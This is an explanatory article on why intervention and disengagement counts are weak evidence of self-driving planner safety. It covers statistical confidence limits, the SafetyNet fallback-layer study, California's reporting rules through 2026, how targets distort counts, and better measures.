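Suppose two planners each need ten interventions per 1,000 km. Planner A keeps a long gap to the car ahead but sometimes fails to react when another car cuts in. Planner B controls its gap precisely but follows just outside the limit that triggers an intervention, and occasionally crosses it by a few centimetres.

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
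| Interventions per 1,000 km | 10 | 10 |
| Usual margin beyond the required gap | 15 m | 1 m |
| Typical correction to acceleration | 4 m/s² for 1.5 s | 0.3 m/s² for 1 s |
| Speed removed by each correction | 6 m/s | 0.3 m/s |

If the layer failed during one of these corrections, planner A would be travelling 6 m/s too fast, which could easily cause a collision, while planner B would be only 0.3 m/s too fast. Planner B depends more on the rule being right. If the required gap turned out to be 4 m too short, planner B would be too close almost all the time, while planner A would usually still have 11 m to spare. An engineer would train A on more cut-ins and change B's reward, but the intervention count doesn't show that the planners need different fixes.

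### What zero interventions can prove

A car that has driven *n* kilometres without an intervention may have a rate of zero, or it may have been lucky. If interventions occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of none in *n* kilometres is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda n}$$

The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting $e^{-\lambda n}=0.05$ gives

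$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100,000 km without an intervention, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the intervention rate is below 3 per 100,000 km, or about one every 33,000 km. The same method gives upper limits for records with a few interventions.

| Interventions in 100,000 km | Upper 95% limit per 100,000 km | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 33,000 km |
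| 1 | 4.7 | 21,000 km |
| 2 | 6.3 | 16,000 km |
| 3 | 7.8 | 13,000 km |

The calculation is simple, but it needs several assumptions:

- the planner, the layer and their settings stayed the same over the whole distance;
- one intervention does not make another more likely;
- the roads, weather and traffic resemble those where the car will drive;
- the log contains every intervention;
- nobody picked the distance because it was clean.

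Software updates often break the first assumption. A company that replaces its planner every month can safely count only the distance since the last update, unless it can show that the update did not matter. The last assumption fails when a company selects its best record. If each of 20 cars has a 5% chance of a clean month by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one car will have a clean month.

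Dated records help to test whether a disengagement rate was constant. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a collection that includes the dates of disengagements in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Analysts can combine these dates with each vehicle's monthly mileage.

The units are also easy to get wrong. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the method to 7.14 million miles without a death and gives an upper limit of 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by 7.14 million is 0.42 per *million* miles, or 42 per 100 million, so the published limit is a hundred times too low. A fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to lower the limit to one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for human drivers in the United States.

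Even a correct limit applies only to the type of event logged. Dangerous situations can occur without any interventions, because the layer may share the planner's perception errors and fail to detect them.

### SafetyNet with and without its layer

A paired test gives better evidence than a count, because it runs one planner through the same scenes with the layer on and off. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test at Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet. The planner learned by imitating 300 hours of human driving. The fallback layer checks each planned trajectory against physical limits, traffic rules and the predicted paths of other road users. If the trajectory fails, the layer generates alternatives, such as keeping a steady distance or making an emergency stop, and from those that pass, it picks the one closest to the planner's trajectory.

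The simulated test used 80 hours of other recordings, cut into 25-second scenes. Other road users kept to their recorded paths but could slow down to avoid the car. The table gives events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Planner alone | Planner with layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Driving much slower than the human did | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

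The left-hand figures describe the planner by itself, which had a collision about every 11 miles. Vitelli and colleagues also counted coming within 5 cm of an obstacle or the road edge as a collision. The 95% reduction describes what the layer adds to this particular planner. The remaining 4.6 collisions include those the layer missed and any it caused. In one failure, the car was close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory did not leave enough room.

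Vitelli and colleagues also trained planners on 5, 50 and 150 hours of driving. Without the safety layer, the planners trained on less than 50 hours had far more collisions. With the layer on, collisions were close to zero for every planner. The researchers consider this an advantage because a team can test an immature planner safely. As with ShieldNN, though, a team can learn almost nothing about the planner from the collision rate of the complete car.

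Since the planner learned without the layer, the test does not measure reliance.

The layer controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time over more than 150 miles in San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. Vitelli and colleagues do not report the number of interventions on the road, the size of the corrections or the share that were necessary. A rough calculation suggests that most interventions were not last-second actions to avoid a collision. At an average of 15 mph, 150 miles takes ten hours, so the layer would have driven for about 47 minutes. At the simulated collision rate, the planner alone would have had about 14 collisions over that distance, which works out to more than three minutes of fallback driving for each collision avoided. Some of that time was probably spent enforcing comfort limits and traffic rules, which the layer also does.

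The causes of the simulated interventions are more useful to an engineer than the total number, because each cause suggests a specific fix. The planner often left the drivable surface because it cut corners, and it sometimes hit large vehicles because it treated all vehicles as similar in size.

### California's disengagement reports

The best-known public count comes from California. The state legalised testing of automated cars in 2012, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for tests with a driver in 2014 and for driverless tests in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Every year, companies had to report each disengagement, its cause, the type of road and whether the driver or the car initiated it. They also had to report the distance each car drove every month.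 In an early report, Google listed 272 technology failures over 14 months that required the driver to take over immediately, according to Automotive Fleet's *Google's Self-Driving Software Still Learning* (2016).

In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the California DMV explains that the reports in its February 2026 annual release, which cover more than 9 million test miles, are not designed for comparing companies. They leave out testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states, as well as all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service.

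The Verge (2020) reported that Waymo and its competitor Cruise had 0.076 and 0.082 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2019, and that both companies rejected the disengagement rate as a measure of their technology. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (Skokan and Mareček, 2025) covers 100,018 disengagements from 12 companies between 2015 and 2022. Apple accounted for 83,423 of them and Waymo for 1,181, although Waymo operated far more vehicles. A gap this large probably reflects what each company chose to report as well as how its cars drove.

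Most disengagements also depend on a driver's judgement. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) found that safety drivers initiated 77% of disengagements from 2019 to 2022. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) put the share at 86% in 5,731 records from 2022 and 2023. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) reviews earlier work in which automatic disengagements became rarer with experience but manual ones stayed frequent. An override layer that brakes harshly for no good reason can provoke manual disengagements, since drivers often take over when a car does this.

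### Trends within one company

Skokan and Mareček argue that the reports are useful for tracking progress over time. Across the 12 companies they studied, the distance between disengagements grew by about 1,100 km a year. Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of the differences in reporting policy, but not changes in roads, drivers or software.

Some of the evidence for progress is weaker than it looks. Skokan and Mareček report a falling disengagement rate for Waymo, which they describe as normalised by *cumulative* distance. If this means they divided each year's disengagements by all the distance driven so far, the rate falls even without progress. A company that drove a million kilometres and had 100 disengagements every year would report a rate of 0.1 per 1,000 km in the first year, 0.05 in the second and 0.033 in the third.

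The totals also don't show changes in the mix of disengagements. Skokan and Mareček give Waymo's yearly increases and its ratio of car-initiated to driver-initiated disengagements, which together imply the following numbers.

| Year | Total | Initiated by the driver | Initiated by the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 103 | 90 | 13 |
| 2020 | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| 2021 | 292 | 141 | 151 |
| 2022 | 164 | 158 | 6 |

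The total number of disengagements fell by 44% between 2021 and 2022. Drivers took over slightly more times, so the whole decline came from the car disengaging its self-driving system fewer times. Skokan and Mareček suggest changes in software or testing as possible reasons. These are raw counts, so a full comparison would also have to divide each one by the distance driven that year.

According to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, the developer Nuro recorded 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. The average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 to 646 miles. With this many events, the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. Harder routes, new software or more cautious drivers could each have caused it, and the totals do not distinguish between these causes.

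### The rules since April 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that ended disengagement reporting. An earlier draft would have required monthly reports that counted every time a test driver thought it appropriate to switch off automated driving. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2024), had welcomed more frequent reports. Developers argued that many disengagements are routine or precautionary, and the California DMV accepted this in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies now report crashes, distance driven and three other kinds of event.

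| Event | What counts | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A human driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably | Cars with a driver |
| Immobilisation | The car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to drive or retrieve it | Driverless cars |
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second removes 3 m/s or more, where the speed limit is at least 35 mph | Test cars only |

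The requirement to report these three events and the distance driven began 120 days after the rules took effect, which was 26 August if the period is counted from the day of adoption.

The new definition of a system failure excludes unnecessary takeovers, such as the six in Seegert and colleagues' test. It also requires companies to decide whether some other takeovers count as failures. If a test driver takes over because a planner that works as designed follows too closely, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The two takeovers for hidden vehicles in the same test raise a similar question, because the planning software had no working function for anticipating such vehicles. The DMV could still require reports in these cases, because the definition includes degraded performance.

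Hard-braking reports are the state's closest record of what an override layer does, although they do not have to specify whether the planner or the layer braked. The DMV set the braking threshold to exclude harmless manoeuvres, so a layer that brakes at 4 m/s², like the one in the earlier RSS example, never triggers a report, however often it acts.

Each report includes the distance to the object and the closing speed. If the object was 20 m away and the gap was shrinking at 10 m/s, the car had two seconds before a collision. The January draft from California DMV (2026) also lists "no recognized object" as a possible trigger. A car whose reports often list this trigger may be braking for false alarms.

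### When the count becomes a target

Penalising interventions during training will reduce their count whether or not the planner becomes much safer. In the earlier buffer example, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 made interventions 16 times rarer but lengthened the gap by only one metre. A penalty can even remove interventions without changing how the car drives, as in the queue example, because the reward alone does not determine how many interventions occur.

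The count can still show whether the penalty worked as intended. For evidence of safety, engineers need a measure they did not use to train the planner or choose between versions of it. They could count how often the gap falls below a stricter limit, or measure collisions in simulation with the override layer off.

A public target creates similar incentives for the company. It can reduce its disengagement count by testing on easier roads or classifying more takeovers as routine. It can also tell test drivers to wait longer before they take over, which is dangerous because at 20 m/s, a driver who waits an extra half second has 10 m less in which to stop. A company that encourages early takeovers protects the public better but reports more disengagements.

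### A fuller set of measures

No single measure distinguishes between all the explanations for a low count, but developers can calculate several measures from logs that record both the proposed and the executed action.

| Measure | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per 1,000 km on each type of road | Whether the count fell because the routes changed | Depends on the layer's settings |
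| Size and duration of each correction | Whether the layer makes small adjustments or prevents crashes | Ignores how the car drives between interventions |
| Distribution of the actual gap minus the required gap | Whether the planner drives at the limit | Misleading if the required gap is wrong |
| Share of interventions that were false alarms | Whether the planner or the layer was at fault | Needs an accurate reconstruction of each scene |
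| Collisions in simulation with the layer off | How well the planner drives alone | Depends on how realistic the simulator is |
| Travel time on the same routes | Whether the planner has become timid | Varies with traffic |

Whether an intervention was a false alarm is better judged by whether the gap was really too short at that moment than by whether a collision would have followed. A rule such as RSS protects against the possibility that the car ahead brakes hard, which it usually doesn't. An engineer who replays the intervention in simulation without the layer may therefore find no collision even though the gap was too short and the layer was right to act. The intervention was a false alarm if a sensor error made a safe gap look unsafe.

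Suppose a planner has 100 interventions in a month. A reconstruction shows that the gap was long enough in 15 of them, and that 5 of the other 85 would have ended in a collision without the layer. Preventing the 15 unnecessary interventions requires better sensing, while the 5 near-collisions require urgent work on the planner. In the remaining 80, the planner drove closer than the rule allows but would not have collided. If a later version has 60 interventions but 10 of them would have ended in a collision, interventions have fallen by 40% while the most dangerous errors have doubled. The doubling could be chance with numbers this small, so the developer would need to run both versions through the same larger set of scenes, with the same layer settings, before choosing between them.
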